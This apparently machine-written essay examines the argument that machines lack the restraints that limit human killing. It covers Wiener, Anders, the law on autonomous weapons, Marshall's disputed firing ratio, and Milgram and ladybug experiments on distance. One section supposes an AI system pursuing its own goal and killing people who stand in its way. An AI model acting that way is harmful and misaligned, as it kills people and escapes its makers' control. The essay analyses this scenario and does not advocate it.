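# Why machines may lack the restraints that limit human killing at scale

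## The argument and its premises

One argument about catastrophic risk holds that machines lack a restraint that limits how many people humans kill. Its proponents observe that human killers mostly know their victims are people. They say this knowledge makes killing hard, and that a large massacre needs many participants who can each overcome that difficulty. Machines do not have this difficulty, so if a government, an armed group or an AI system could kill through machines alone, the number of dead would no longer depend on how many people were willing to kill.

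The argument involves two kinds of reluctance. Social restraint holds a person back from killing because they see the victim as a person, or because others would object or refuse to take part. For example, a soldier may lower his rifle because he can see the other man's face. Moral inhibition is a reluctance to harm because the act feels wrong, rather than from fear for oneself or fear of punishment. A soldier who would not shoot a prisoner even if nobody could ever find out shows this kind of reluctance. A soldier who stays in the trench because he is afraid of dying shows neither, although he kills no one.

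### Wiener, Anders and the Hiroshima pilot

The worry is much older than current AI. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described an early form of it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). His concern extended beyond metal machines to organisations, including armies and corporations, that use people "as cogs and levers and rods". He wrote that it makes little difference that the parts of such a machine are alive. He also discussed a governing machine, which a Dominican friar had imagined in a newspaper review of his earlier book. Wiener thought it far too crude to take control of anybody, but he feared that people might use it to control others. He worried more about machines that learn, because nothing would oblige them to decide as their makers would have decided.

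Nine years later the philosopher Günther Anders applied a similar thought to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who was by then a patient in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly had flown the weather plane over Hiroshima, about 45 minutes ahead of the bomb, and reported that the target was clear. Anders wrote to him on 3 June 1959, and *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) contains the correspondence that followed. Anders told him that technology now allows people to serve "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they can neither see nor imagine, and so to become "guiltlessly guilty".

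In a letter the following month, Anders enclosed his "Commandments in the Atomic Age", a short code that a German newspaper had printed in 1957. It already contains nearly all of the argument about restraint. Anders wrote that "the more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance". A person can at best repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, he argued, yet destroying a hundred thousand people presents no difficulty, because a deed of that size is too large for imagination or feeling to obstruct.

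Eatherly is weak evidence for Anders's account. Bryden (1962), in *The Myth of Major Eatherly*, reviewed the letters with some distaste, noting that the pilot had suffered a nervous breakdown in 1943, well before Hiroshima, and that Anders had made a symbol of a man he had never met. Bryden also wrote that forty-two other flyers had decided, on the information they had, to obey "what seemed a terrible but necessary order". If that is right, they saw that the act was terrible but believed they had sufficient reason for it. Their restraint would then have given way to reasons, whereas in Anders's account restraint never engages because the deed is too large to imagine.

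### The premises

Wiener and Anders wrote warnings, and neither set out his reasoning in steps. To test the idea one has to do so:

1. Perceiving victims as people, together with moral inhibition, restrains human killing (the restraint premise).
2. This restraint has limited the scale of killing, because large killings needed many people (the scale premise).
3. Automated systems lack this restraint (the machine premise).
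4. Nothing else reliably takes its place (the substitute premise).
5. Therefore, automated killing can reach scales that human killing would not.

The conclusion is only about what can happen, and it leaves open whether anyone will want to kill on such a scale.

The restraint premise is a psychological claim. It would be in doubt if ordinary people readily killed when someone in authority told them to, or if those who hold their fire did so mostly out of fear.

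The scale premise claims that large killings needed many people and that those people's restraint limited the killing. Most large killings did need many people, but it does not follow that restraint limited them, since the limit may have been ammunition, transport or an opposing army. A simple calculation shows how much restraint could matter. Suppose that a killing needs 1,000 participants, that each has a 1 in 100 chance of refusing, independently of the rest, and that nobody can replace a person who refuses. The chance that all of them take part is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten participants, the chance is about 90 per cent. On these assumptions, even weak restraint protects the victims well when a killing needs many people, and automation removes that protection by removing the need for them.

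If the organiser can replace those who refuse, he can expect 1,089 of 1,100 candidates to comply, which is more than he needs, so the same restraint protects nobody. Real participants also do not decide independently, since one person's refusal may encourage others to refuse and one person's compliance may shame others into complying. The scale premise therefore depends less on how strongly people felt than on how hard it was to replace those who refused, which is a question for historians.

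The machine premise is trivially true of simple devices such as pressure plates, which have no conscience. For more complicated systems, its truth depends on what counts as restraint. Wiener distinguished a machine with a statistical preference for certain behaviour, which may still behave otherwise, from a machine whose builders have rigidly fixed some of its behaviour, which he called constraint. A modern example of a preference is trained refusal, a language model's learned tendency to decline instructions it treats as harmful. A modern example of a constraint is a geographical boundary outside which a munition will not detonate. Neither involves perceiving the victim as a person, so the machine premise can be true of systems that have them. But if they work, they count against the substitute premise.

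That leaves the substitute premise as the most vulnerable of the four, because one dependable replacement would refute it. The fair standard for "reliably", though, is the record of human restraint, which has often failed, rather than a safeguard that never fails.

### Weapons, targeting software and the law

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and take the US Defense Department's wording as their model. They point out that the definition covers missile interception systems and landmines, and that it does not require AI. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. A commander can switch the gun off, but while it is on it selects its own targets.

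Diplomats have arrived at similar language. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, treats a weapon as autonomous even if a person has specified what kind of target it should look for. The group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript of September 2026. This has not led to a binding definition. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a review conference in November failed to open treaty negotiations.

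A targeting decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person approves the attack. Armed forces divide a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Decision-support software can work on every step before "engage", and an autonomous weapon carries out that step as well. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less troubling for a machine to follow a target that a person has identified than for a machine to find the target and hand it to a person to follow. On that view, decision-support software may perform the step that matters most even though it does not fire, so it is not necessarily less worrying than an autonomous weapon.

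Two duties in the law of armed conflict, distinction and proportionality, apply to every weapon. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

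Neither duty limits how many combatants an army may kill. A weapon that complied perfectly with both could still kill on an enormous scale, so legal compliance alone cannot refute the substitute premise. Other rules protect combatants who are wounded or who surrender. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not seriously risk violating those rules too.

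### Whose restraint is missing

People who make the argument do not always mean the same thing by it. Some mean that once a weapon is activated, nothing in it will hesitate to kill. This version depends on all four premises. The machine premise alone is far from enough to establish the conclusion, since a rifle has no restraint either and the person holding it may have plenty. The weapon matters because it replaces people who might have refused to kill, and their absence affects the scale of killing only if refusals used to limit it. Someone still gives the order, and this version does not imply that the person giving it has become more callous.

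In another version of the argument, people who kill through automated systems stop perceiving their victims as people, or stop feeling that the decision is theirs. Wiener had this in mind when he warned against throwing one's responsibility onto a machine. This version still needs the scale and substitute premises, and it needs the restraint premise because people must have a restraint before they can lose it. It replaces the machine premise with the claim that using automated systems weakens the user's restraint. That claim could be true of decision-support software, where a person approves every strike, and false of an autonomous weapon whose operators understand exactly what they are launching. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023), which begins from Anders and Wiener, defends both this version and the one about weapons, and the two are easy to read as a single claim.

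In the remaining version, an AI system pursues a goal of its own, people are in the way, and nothing in the system counts against killing them. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's claim that machines without consciousness would be sociopaths belongs here. So does Wiener's remark that a learning machine might change without notice into one doing a totally different task, if its builders had not fixed the rules of the game as constraints. This version relies mostly on the machine and substitute premises. If humans turned out to kill without much reluctance, such an AI would be no safer, and the conclusion would lose only its contrast with human killing. The restraint and scale premises become relevant if the AI has to work through people, and then they are reassuring, because people can refuse. This version also depends on two claims that are not in the list: that an AI would come to have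 a goal whose pursuit kills people, and that it would have the means.

Evidence for one version of the argument may therefore not support another. For example, if operators approve strikes too quickly, that is a reason to worry about users, but it has no bearing on what an AI system would do for purposes of its own.

### Registering a death

Proponents often state the machine premise as the claim that machines do not register deaths as deaths. In the broadest sense, an agent registers a death if the death changes what the agent does next. The agent may sense the death, as when a change in the victim's body alters its behaviour. It may represent the death as a death, so that something in the agent stands for the fact that a person has died or will die, and not just that a target is gone. Or it may give the death weight as a reason for or against acting.

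A landmine does none of these. Its fuse responds to the pressure of a foot, so it reacts to a person's presence. What then happens to the person has no effect on the mine, because it has already exploded. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover autonomous weapons on the same ground, if they are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

The crews over Hiroshima are harder to classify. Nobody aboard could sense an individual death from that height, and the work gave little sign that this mission was different. Eatherly's tasks that day were much like those of his earlier flights, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026). The men could represent the deaths, since they knew that a bomb on a city kills its inhabitants, but only as a quantity and not as particular people. They seem to have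 differed in how much weight they gave those deaths. Joe Stiborik, the radar man on the Enola Gay, which dropped the bomb, said it was "just a bigger bomb" to him. The flyers Bryden described, who thought the order terrible, gave the deaths weight but let other reasons prevail. Eatherly apparently felt the weight afterwards. The foreword to his letters describes him stuffing banknotes into envelopes for Hiroshima and attempting suicide in 1950. Deaths that gain weight only afterwards may restrain a person's next act, but they cannot restrain the act that caused them.

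A sniper sees one person through a scope, watches that person fall and knows what has happened. He has sensed and represented the death, but that doesn't settle what weight he gives it. One sniper holds his fire because the man in the scope is washing his shirt. Another shoots and regrets it for years. Others keep a tally and want it to grow, so deaths have weight for them, but in favor of killing. The premise about machines therefore has to be about whether they give deaths weight against killing. Accurate sensors and an accurate record of the dead would not make a machine restrained, and if its designers had rewarded it for kills, it could use the same record to kill more.

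## Whether soldiers resist killing

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who helped found the study of animal behaviour, argued in *On Aggression* (published in German in 1963) that animals with dangerous natural weapons, such as wolves and ravens, evolved inhibitions against using them on their own kind. Humans, in his view, had little need for a strong inhibition because their teeth and nails were too weak to kill easily, and a victim usually had time to flee or submit. They therefore had only a weak inhibition when they invented weapons. Lorenz thought that long-range weapons weakened it further, because someone who shoots from a distance does not see or hear the things that would trigger it. Writers sometimes cite him as evidence that humans have a powerful instinct against killing, although he thought their inhibition was weak.

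Later ethologists rejected much of what he wrote about animals. Lions kill cubs, wolves kill other wolves, and between 1974 and 1977 one community of chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania destroyed a neighbouring one. Biologists also gave up the idea that animals hold back for the good of the species, since natural selection favours traits that help individuals and their relatives reproduce.

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price explained restraint in animal contests without that idea. In a simple version of their model, two animals compete for something worth V. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured and loses C, while a "dove" only makes threats and retreats if attacked. If C is greater than V, the proportion of hawks settles at V/C, because above that level hawks injure one another so often that they do worse than doves. If V is 20 and C is 100, one animal in five is a hawk, but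 if C falls to 20 or less, all of them are.

The model describes contests over food or mates, not war. But its animals show a good deal of restraint because fighting might hurt them, without giving any weight to the opponent's life. Soldiers could hold back for the same reason.

### Marshall's ratio of fire

The best-known evidence that soldiers resist killing comes from S.L.A. Marshall, an American journalist who served as an army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he wrote that on average no more than 15 per cent of the men in an infantry company fired at the enemy during an engagement, and that even the best companies reached only 25 per cent. He wrote that the rest "may face danger but they will not fight". His figures include men who used grenades or machine guns as well as those who fired rifles.

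Marshall said that he got the figures from group interviews. After a night battle on Makin Island in the Pacific in November 1943, he gathered the survivors and questioned them together for four days until their accounts agreed. He claimed to have since used the method with about 400 rifle companies. He explained the failure to fire in different ways. In one passage he blamed a "fear of aggression" that civilisation instils and that unconsciously keeps a man from firing. In others he blamed ordinary fear, or most people's habit of letting a minority do the work.

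In the 1980s Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, and Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe, searched for Marshall's data. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* made their findings widely known in 1989. The number of companies Marshall said he had interviewed rose to 603 in his lectures, then fell to "something over 500" by 1957. Marshall had recommended spending two to four days on each company, and Spiller calculated that 400 interviews would have taken him until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculations his figures required. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

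Evidence from the one battle Marshall certainly studied this way suggests the opposite. According to American Heritage, the army's history of Makin, which two colleagues edited from his manuscript, describes "trigger-happy" men. An engineer ran along the shore shouting that 150 Japanese were in the trees. Soldiers fired wildly at the bushes, and kept firing after he admitted he had seen nobody and their officers had ordered them to stop.

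Marshall's later work offers no better support. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, interviewed Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall meeting with about half a dozen men in a bunker for an hour or two at a time, taking a few cryptic notes, and bringing up firing only incidentally. Chambers thought Marshall's World War II figure was probably a guess.

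John Westover, Marshall's assistant in Europe, defended Marshall in a letter published in American Heritage as *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He put the number of interviews at perhaps a hundred and agreed that Marshall had not asked who fired, since soldiers would answer about as truthfully as schoolchildren asked about brushing their teeth. He still believed Marshall was essentially right, because he had himself seen many men who skulked or who preferred the guardhouse to facing fire. If he was right, many soldiers did not fight, but mainly out of fear rather than conscience.

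Few soldiers may fire even when nobody refuses to shoot, because many can also be held in reserve. Leinbaugh pointed out that in a textbook attack a division keeps one regiment in reserve, each attacking regiment keeps back a battalion, each battalion a company, and each company a platoon. If each unit has three parts, the share of riflemen in the assault is two-thirds to the power of four, or about 20 per cent. This does not explain Marshall's number, which was about companies in action, but it shows that such a number means little unless we know which men had somebody to shoot at. In another letter, *Marshall Continued* in American Heritage, a rifleman from General Patton's army remembered that everyone was eager to shoot but the enemy hardly ever showed themselves.

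### Grossman's extension and Engen's reply

Marshall's figures reached a new audience through *On Killing* (1995), by Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist. Grossman argued that most people resist killing other humans so strongly that many soldiers have died rather than do it, and that many of those who did fire aimed to miss. In his account, armies overcame this resistance after 1945 by conditioning recruits to shoot by reflex at human-shaped targets, which raised the firing rate, again by Marshall's figures, to 55 per cent in Korea and above 90 per cent in Vietnam.

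Grossman's *Defeating the Enemy's Will* also draws on a wartime study by Swank and Marchand, which found that after 60 days of continuous combat 98 per cent of surviving soldiers became psychiatric casualties, and that the other 2 per cent tended towards "aggressive psychopathic personalities". This is evidence about how long men can endure combat, but it does not show that the 98 per cent had been unable to kill during those 60 days.

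Grossman argued that fear does not fully explain why soldiers break down. Civilians under bombing were afraid and exhausted for months but did not break down as soldiers did, so he thought soldiers must also be burdened by the enemy's personal hatred and their own resistance to killing. The comparison is suggestive, but civilians did not have to leave their shelters and walk towards the guns. Medics would be a better comparison because they share the riflemen's danger but do not kill.

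He also acknowledged that normal people can kill when they are in a group, when someone in authority is present, or when the enemy runs away. These exceptions cover a large part of war, so the resistance may be real but would not protect many people.

In *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (2011), the Canadian historian Robert Engen disputed both Marshall's evidence and the conclusion drawn from it. He observed that even if Marshall's figures were accurate, Marshall had at best interviewed each company about one action, so he could not know whether the same men failed to fire every time or different men did so on different days. Only the first pattern would suggest that some soldiers are unable to kill. Engen listed other reasons for not firing that historians can document, including exhaustion, lack of a target, orders, and informal truces.

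He gave most attention to fire discipline, the deliberate holding of fire. Canadian instructors taught it because a soldier who shoots too early gives away his position and wastes ammunition. A training article from May 1944 told men to wait "even if you are frantically excited". On this view, a soldier who did not fire may have been doing his job well.

Engen had also found evidence that anyone can check, in questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in shortly after leaving combat. His book on them, *Canadians Under Fire*, draws on 161 forms. *Against A Noble Lie*, Book and Sword's review of the book, reports that no officer complained of too little fire or of large-scale failure to take part. Many complained of too much fire. British and Canadian teams also studied the use of infantry weapons in over 100 rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945. They interviewed privates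 as well as officers, and do not seem to have noticed a problem either.

This is much better evidence than Marshall's, though it measures something slightly different. Officers who complain of too much fire are describing how many bullets were fired, while Marshall was estimating how many men fired, and a few machine-gunners can fire a great many bullets. A man who fires also isn't necessarily trying to kill. Still, it is hard to believe that three-quarters of a company could have stayed out of the fighting without any of these officers mentioning it.

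In 1987 Russell Glenn surveyed 258 Vietnam veterans of the US 1st Cavalry Division, and he summarised the results in an article republished by HistoryNet. Only nine said they had never fired at the enemy. The veterans estimated that in a typical engagement about 84 per cent of men with individual weapons fired, and about 90 per cent of those with machine guns and other crew-served weapons. Of those who explained why a comrade had not fired, 80 per cent mentioned fear, and personal beliefs played only a small part. The veterans were recalling events from some twenty years earlier, and Grossman could reply that the army had by then trained soldiers out of their resistance to killing. But he relied on Marshall for evidence that soldiers had resisted killing in the Second World War.

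### Tension, pleasure and safety

The sociologist Randall Collins agrees with Grossman that killing at close quarters is difficult but disagrees about why. In *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence*, Collins (2009) drew on photographs, video recordings and eyewitness accounts of fights, riots and battles. He found that most confrontations end in bluster, and that people who do attack are usually clumsy and often hit the wrong person. He attributes this to what he calls confrontational tension and fear. In his account, people who face each other tend to fall into a common mood and rhythm. Attacking someone goes against that tendency, and the resulting stress spoils the attack.

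Collins lists five ways that successful attackers get around the tension: they pick a weak victim, stage a fair fight before an audience, attack from a distance, deceive the victim until the last moment, or absorb themselves in technique. Snipers use several of these at once. They hide, so the target cannot look back at them, and they think about wind and range instead of the man.

Collins also repeats Marshall's figure of 15 to 25 per cent, and his theory loses that support, but his evidence from civilian fights does not depend on it. His explanation falls between conscience and cowardice. In a later interview with The Conversation, *Face to face, humans are not good at violence*, he said the inhibition comes from face-to-face communication with the opponent. That makes it a kind of social restraint, because it requires engaging with the opponent as a person. It differs from moral inhibition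 because a man who is certain that he ought to kill may still find his hands shaking.

Other soldiers seem to have felt little reluctance. In *An Intimate History of Killing* (1999), the historian Joanna Bourke used letters, diaries and memoirs from both world wars and Vietnam to show that some men enjoyed killing. One of them was Henry de Man, a Belgian socialist who commanded trench mortars in the First World War. After a direct hit threw bodies into the air, he had to admit to himself that it was one of the happiest moments of his life. Bourke found that the same man could feel both guilt and pleasure. We cannot tell from her sources how common the pleasure was, since people choose what to write down and some like to shock, but the sources do rule out the claim that every normal person recoils from killing.

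The primatologist Richard Wrangham offers a reason why reluctance to kill might vary so much. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) he separates reactive aggression, a hot response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and has a goal. He argues that humans are unusually slow to react aggressively but unusually good at planned aggression. People who plan a killing prefer to attack when the victim can't hurt them. Chimpanzees behave in a similar way. In a 2014 study of 18 chimpanzee communities, which Wrangham co-wrote, the attackers in lethal attacks typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. Bonobos, which are just as closely related to us, hardly ever kill one another, so the comparison with apes does not settle what humans inherited. But Collins found a similar pattern among humans in riots, where a small group typically beats a single person who has fallen.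 If Wrangham and Collins are right, people find it much easier to kill when they are safe than to fight when they are at risk.

### Distress after killing

Many soldiers who have killed suffer for it afterwards. In a 2010 study, Shira Maguen and colleagues examined screening data from 2,797 American soldiers back from Iraq. Forty per cent said they had killed or been responsible for a killing. These soldiers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more alcohol abuse, more anger and more trouble in their relationships, even after the researchers accounted for how much combat each had seen. In 2002, Rachel MacNair had reported a similar link among Vietnam veterans.

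The link between killing and later distress might partly reflect danger, because soldiers who kill tend to have been in the worst of the fighting, and questionnaires about combat exposure measure that only roughly. Even if killing itself causes the distress, these soldiers may not have been reluctant beforehand. A driver who accidentally kills a child may suffer for the rest of his life, but he had no inhibition to overcome, because he never meant to do it. A soldier may shoot by reflex or in anger and learn only later what the death means to him. The studies also cover people who did kill, so they provide the least evidence about those whom restraint stopped.

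Distress at killing does not always restrain a soldier the next time. EJMAS's review of Grossman's *On Killing* mentions that some killers swear never to do it again and others become more and more pitiless.

### Telling conscience from fear

Most of this evidence concerns men who were in danger, which makes conscience hard to tell from fear. When a soldier is safe, fear for himself should disappear, and any remaining hesitation must have another source. In *Goodbye to All That* (1929), Robert Graves recalls watching from a concealed loophole as a German took a bath about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he passed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed him. Graves ran little risk, and the German was not looking at him, so neither fear nor confrontational tension explains his reluctance. Collins notes that artillery crews shirk less than riflemen, which seems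 to suggest that fear holds riflemen back, but artillery crews are both safer and less able to see their victims, so conscience could also explain the difference. Drone crews, who are safe and can see their victims, and laboratory studies that vary distance allow a cleaner comparison.

Another test is to keep the danger the same and change the target. If soldiers under equal threat will shoot a man carrying a rifle but not one carrying a stretcher, their restraint depends on who the target is or what he is doing.

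Following one man over time also helps to distinguish fear from conviction, because fear comes and goes with the shooting, whereas a conviction should last. According to HistoryNet, the veterans who answered Glenn's survey mostly described the pattern expected of fear, in which a man who froze or took cover would often fire later in the same engagement. They also knew examples of conviction. One remembered a medic, a conscientious objector, who said he would not fire even if the enemy were overrunning his platoon.

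Missed shots are harder to interpret than Grossman supposed, because a soldier who aims high out of conscience and one whose hands tremble may miss in the same way. To tell them apart, one would have to know whether the soldier also misses when he is calm and not under fire.

Marshall wrote that Army psychiatrists had found that fear of killing caused more battle failure than fear of being killed, a remark quoted in History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall*. Given what Spiller found in Marshall's records, Marshall's word is not enough to establish this. On the better evidence, fear and tactics account for most of the failure to fire, and moral inhibition for a small part.

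The difference matters once a machine takes over the risk. If soldiers mostly hold back because they might die, a remotely operated or autonomous weapon removes that limit for everyone on the side that uses it. In Maynard Smith and Price's model, C falls while V stays the same. More people could die even though nobody had become more callous, and a human operator in a safe room would be nearly as free of the limit as a machine. Moral inhibition can survive in a person who is safe, provided that he still decides on the attack and understands what it will do, so automation removes it only when no such person is left. Confrontational tension disappears when killer and victim no longer face each other, and artillery had already separated them long before computers.

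Fear also does little to protect the people this argument is about. It can hold back a soldier who faces an armed enemy, but he has little reason to fear prisoners or unarmed villagers. Whatever protects them has to be some form of social restraint or moral inhibition, and soldiers' refusals to take part in massacres are better evidence of that than their failure to fire in battle.

The restraint premise therefore holds only in a modest form. Some people hold back from killing, sometimes even when they are in no danger, because they see the victim as a person or because the act feels wrong. There is no reliable figure for how many do. There is no good evidence that most soldiers are unable to kill, and comrades, orders, training and distance can all overcome reluctance. Such restraint could still limit large-scale killing, but only if the organisers cannot give the task to someone else, as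 Graves did when he passed on the rifle.

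## How perceiving a victim restrains harm

Robert Graves, safe behind his loophole, did not want to shoot an enemy soldier he saw taking a bath. Psychologists usually explain this kind of reluctance in three steps. A person perceives something about the victim, such as a cry, a frightened face, or a sign that this is a particular human being. The perception causes an unpleasant feeling, and the feeling stops the act. Any of these steps can fail. A gunner may never see the people he is shelling, a torturer may see his victim's pain and feel nothing, and a soldier may feel sick and fire anyway.

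### Blair's violence inhibition model

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have a violence inhibition mechanism. He borrowed the idea from Lorenz and other ethologists, who had observed that a dog will often stop attacking when its opponent bares its throat. Blair suggested that signs of human distress, such as a sad face or crying, similarly make an attacker want to withdraw.

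A reflex like this comes too late if the first blow kills, so Blair's account also depends on learning. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues explain how this would work. A child who hits or pushes other children keeps seeing them cry, until the act itself becomes unpleasant to him. He can then hold back before he hurts anyone, even when he cannot see the victim's face.

The evidence for the model is mixed. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* cites a study in which a sad face ended children's aggression. Blair's later claim that aggressive people are poor at perceiving distress, particularly fear, has held up less well. In *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*, Stein, Gehrer and colleagues (2024) tested 65 men in prison for violent offences and found no sign that they processed fearful faces worse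 than 60 people of similar age outside prison. It seems that a man can recognise that someone is afraid and still attack him. The prisoners were, however, more inclined to see anger in ambiguous faces.

Some evidence also suggests that moral inhibition against harming others is separate from fear for oneself. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a dementia study of a few dozen people, found that those with a weaker aversion to harming others also showed less concern for other people's feelings. Aversion to harming themselves was not linked to this concern. The study is too small to settle the question.

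### Aversion to the act itself

Cushman and colleagues tested whether people dislike harming others only because of what happens to the victim, or also because of the act itself. They recruited 108 volunteers and asked some of them to carry out five pretend attacks, which everyone knew would hurt nobody. They hit an assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under his trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Others watched someone else do these things. A comparison group made similar movements that didn't mimic harm, such as cutting a cardboard loaf.

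Cushman and colleagues measured how much the volunteers' blood vessels tightened, which is a sign of stress. In the minute before an action, the measure rose by an average of 75 units in people about to attack, 34 in people about to watch, and 29 in the comparison group. If concern for the victim explained everything, those who watched should have reacted as strongly as those who attacked. The researchers concluded that people also have an aversion to the act itself, which they learn in roughly the way Blair described.

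The experiment provides less evidence about whether the aversion stops anyone. Only one volunteer declined to perform any of the actions, although the experimenter had told them all that they could skip any they liked. The violence was fake, so they had little reason to stop. Volunteers who reacted more strongly were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several in hypothetical dilemmas, but the correlation was modest (−0.32).

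The study's implications for weapons are more worrying. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb does not look or feel like violence, so it may not trigger the aversion. Children learn that hitting makes people cry, but they press thousands of buttons without making anyone cry. If this is right, part of human restraint depends on the movements that killing requires, and a new weapon can remove that part by requiring different movements. Concern about the outcome could remain, but only if the person knows what the button does and thinks about it.

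Physical force may matter less than this suggests. In *Simulating Moral Actions* (2017), Francis, Terbeck and colleagues gave 40 students dilemmas in which they could save several people by killing one with their own hands, for example by stabbing him. Half of the students answered questions on a keyboard, and the other half acted by pushing a robotic arm that resisted like a soft object. Those who pushed the arm chose to kill in 54 per cent of the dilemmas, while those at the keyboard said they would do it in 41 per cent and called it acceptable in 33 per cent. When the researchers added a lifelike sculpture of a human to a virtual-reality version, people also chose to kill more often than they endorsed it on paper. Francis and colleagues noted that the violence in Cushman's experiment saved nobody. Perhaps people can overcome the aversion fairly easily when violence has a purpose, as it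 nearly always does in war.

### Milgram's four distances

The best-known evidence about distance comes from Stanley Milgram, an American psychologist who ran his obedience experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. A member of the public played a teacher and gave a learner what he believed were electric shocks. The shocks grew stronger with each wrong answer, up to 450 volts, and an experimenter told the teacher to go on whenever he hesitated. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In four versions of the experiment, Milgram brought the learner progressively closer. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets:

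| Where the learner was | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall but not crying out | 26 of 40 |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 25 of 40 |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Beside the teacher, who had to hold his hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |

Obedience fell from 65 per cent to 30 per cent as the learner came closer, so closeness evidently restrained people. But the pattern does not fit Blair's model very well. In that model, cries should stop an attacker, yet adding them made almost no difference, and obedience dropped when the learner was in the same room.

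Milgram thought that several things besides sympathy might explain this. A learner in the same room could watch the teacher, who might then feel ashamed. The connection between the switch and the pain was harder to ignore, and the learner became a possible ally against the experimenter. Some of these explanations are closer to Collins's idea that people find it hard to attack someone who is facing them than to Blair's idea that distress inhibits violence. In pilot studies, some teachers who could dimly see the learner through glass turned their heads away, apparently because they found the sight unpleasant, and went on giving shocks.

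The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman generalized from results like these. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) recounts his view that it is difficult to harm a person we touch and quite easy to be cruel to someone we neither see nor hear. Milgram's figures fit this pattern, but the difference they show is less sharp. Twelve men forced the learner's hand onto the plate to the very end. Of the 40 teachers who could hear only pounding on a wall, 14 refused to finish, so some people hold back even when they perceive very little of the victim.

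The numbers call for caution because, as Haslam and colleagues note, the experimenter often departed from his script and many teachers doubted that the set-up was real. If a learner in the next room was less convincing than one beside the teacher, disbelief explains some of the apparent effect of distance. But when Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, closeness to the learner was associated with lower obedience even after they adjusted for other differences between conditions. Only 3 of 20 teachers continued to the end when the learner was a friend or relative, compared with 37 of 40 when the participant read out the questions and somebody else pressed the switch.

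In *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, Doliński and Grzyb (2024) varied distance within a single experiment, whereas Milgram had run his conditions one after another. They randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements and, for ethical reasons, stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 people obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere (Medical Xpress, *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 2024). Obedience was higher when the experimenter was in the room, and highest when he was there and the learner was not. A soldier who operates a weapon from a control room, with his commander beside him and his target far away, is in much the same position.

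This experiment is the best support for the idea that perceiving a victim restrains people, but it also indicates how weak the restraint can be. Even with the learner in the room, 71 per cent of participants did everything they were told.

### Killing ladybugs by remote control

Milgram's participants believed they were hurting someone, but few of them thought they had agreed to kill. A 2017 experiment by Abraham Rutchick and colleagues, described in Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, studied killing more directly by using insects. The researchers showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs but killed none. They gave each student ten ladybugs in capsules and asked them to kill at least two. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it over a video link, and half of those believed it was on the other side of the country.

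Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer insects than those on the video link. It made no significant difference whether the remote students thought the machine was down the corridor or in another state, so the effect apparently depended on presence rather than distance.

*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Rutchick co-wrote, reported a different pattern. The researchers recruited 219 students for the same task. Four withdrew once they learned what the machine did or how to use it, and the researchers excluded ten more who had not believed that the ladybugs were dying, leaving 205. Remote students reported less negative feeling than those beside the machine, averaging 5.06 against 5.91 on a 9-point scale, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also killed more insects beyond the required two, averaging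 4.96 against 4.37, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This result does not rule out an effect of remoteness on killing. The estimate was 0.18 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with effects from slight in the opposite direction to moderate in the expected one (−0.09 to 0.46). Katz and colleagues also report an indirect effect, in which remote students felt less bad and students who felt less bad killed more. However, they asked about feelings after the killing, when a student who had just killed ten ladybugs may have had a motive to understate how much it had bothered him.

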